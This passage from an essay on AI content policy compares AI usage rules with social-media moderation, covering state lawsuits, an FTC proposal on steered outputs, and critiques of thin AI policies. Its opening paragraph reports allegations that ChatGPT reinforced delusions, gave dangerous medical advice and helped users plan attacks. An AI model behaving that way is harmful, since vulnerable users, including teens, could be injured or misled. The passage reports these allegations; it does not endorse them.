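On the same day as the FTC's demands, eight states made similar claims in suits against OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many competing products lacked. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed Meta's settlement over children's safety. The states were therefore extending to AI a kind of scrutiny that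 social media companies already faced.

In an earlier proposal, from July 2026, the FTC warned that companies might deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) emphasized that the risk came from failing to disclose the changes clearly. EFF urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, and Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected to the government making itself "the arbiter of truth."

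If the FTC adopts this approach, keeping internal guidelines private may become riskier when those guidelines steer answers in ways users would not expect. But publishing more detail gives regulators more statements to test. Consumer law could therefore push a cautious company toward either fuller disclosure or vaguer promises, so it doesn't clearly support the prediction that public rules will become more specific.

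### Whether the lessons carry over

Carozza and Nossel, members of Meta's Oversight Board, believe AI companies should learn from platforms. They call AI content policies "paper-thin," comparing Meta's AI use policy, at about three pages, with its community standards, at about 80. They expect AI bans on "impersonation" and "disinformation" to raise the same problems of interpretation that platforms faced. They also want users to be able to challenge harmful answers and reach a person in severe cases.

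The argument about interpretation is probably right, as the confusion over OpenAI's rule on licensed advice showed. The page counts are less convincing because they compare different kinds of document. Meta also had more than 200 pages of unpublished chatbot standards, so its AI rules were more extensive than its published policies suggested.

Their proposal for complaints also works less well in private conversations. If a Facebook post falsely accuses a builder of fraud, he or a friend may see it and report it, but he may lose a prospective customer without ever learning that a chatbot made the same accusation.

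Vykhrest likewise wants AI companies to consult affected communities, disclose failures before somebody leaks them, and build safety into products from the start. The last suits AI better than it suited platforms, because developers can train a model before anyone uses it. However, Vykhrest, Carozza and Nossel mostly recommend what companies should do. Companies may ignore even sound advice, so these recommendations are weak evidence of how companies will behave.

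*Speed-Running Content Moderation* agrees that the same tensions have returned. It compares working on Meta's generative AI team to repeating 15 years of moderation decisions at high speed. But the essay argues that platforms were wrong to organize those decisions around whether a post should stay up. A chatbot has no post to remove, so its developer should ask what a good answer would be.

Iyer's experience supports part of this criticism. He said that Meta could reduce hate speech to fairly low levels once it had defined the term, but people kept finding harm that the definition didn't cover. For example, someone can stir up hatred by publicizing one immigrant's crime without breaking the policy. Iyer concluded that platforms should rely more on design and less on adding rules. AI companies could therefore have learned the limits of rules from platforms, so the two sides of this debate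 are closer than they first appear.

Asking what a good answer would be works well when training can shape the model's reply. A man with chest pain needs to know whether to call an ambulance, and a rule that only permits medical information won't ensure that the model tells him. The essay's alternative is to judge answers by what experts consider reasonable, but someone still has to decide which answers fall outside that range.

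The approach is less useful for agents and enforcement, which require yes-or-no decisions such as whether to send a payment or close an account. A usage policy is also part of a contract, so customers need to know which uses could lead to losing access. The essay's criticism therefore applies more to model specifications than to usage policies, which must divide uses into permitted and prohibited.
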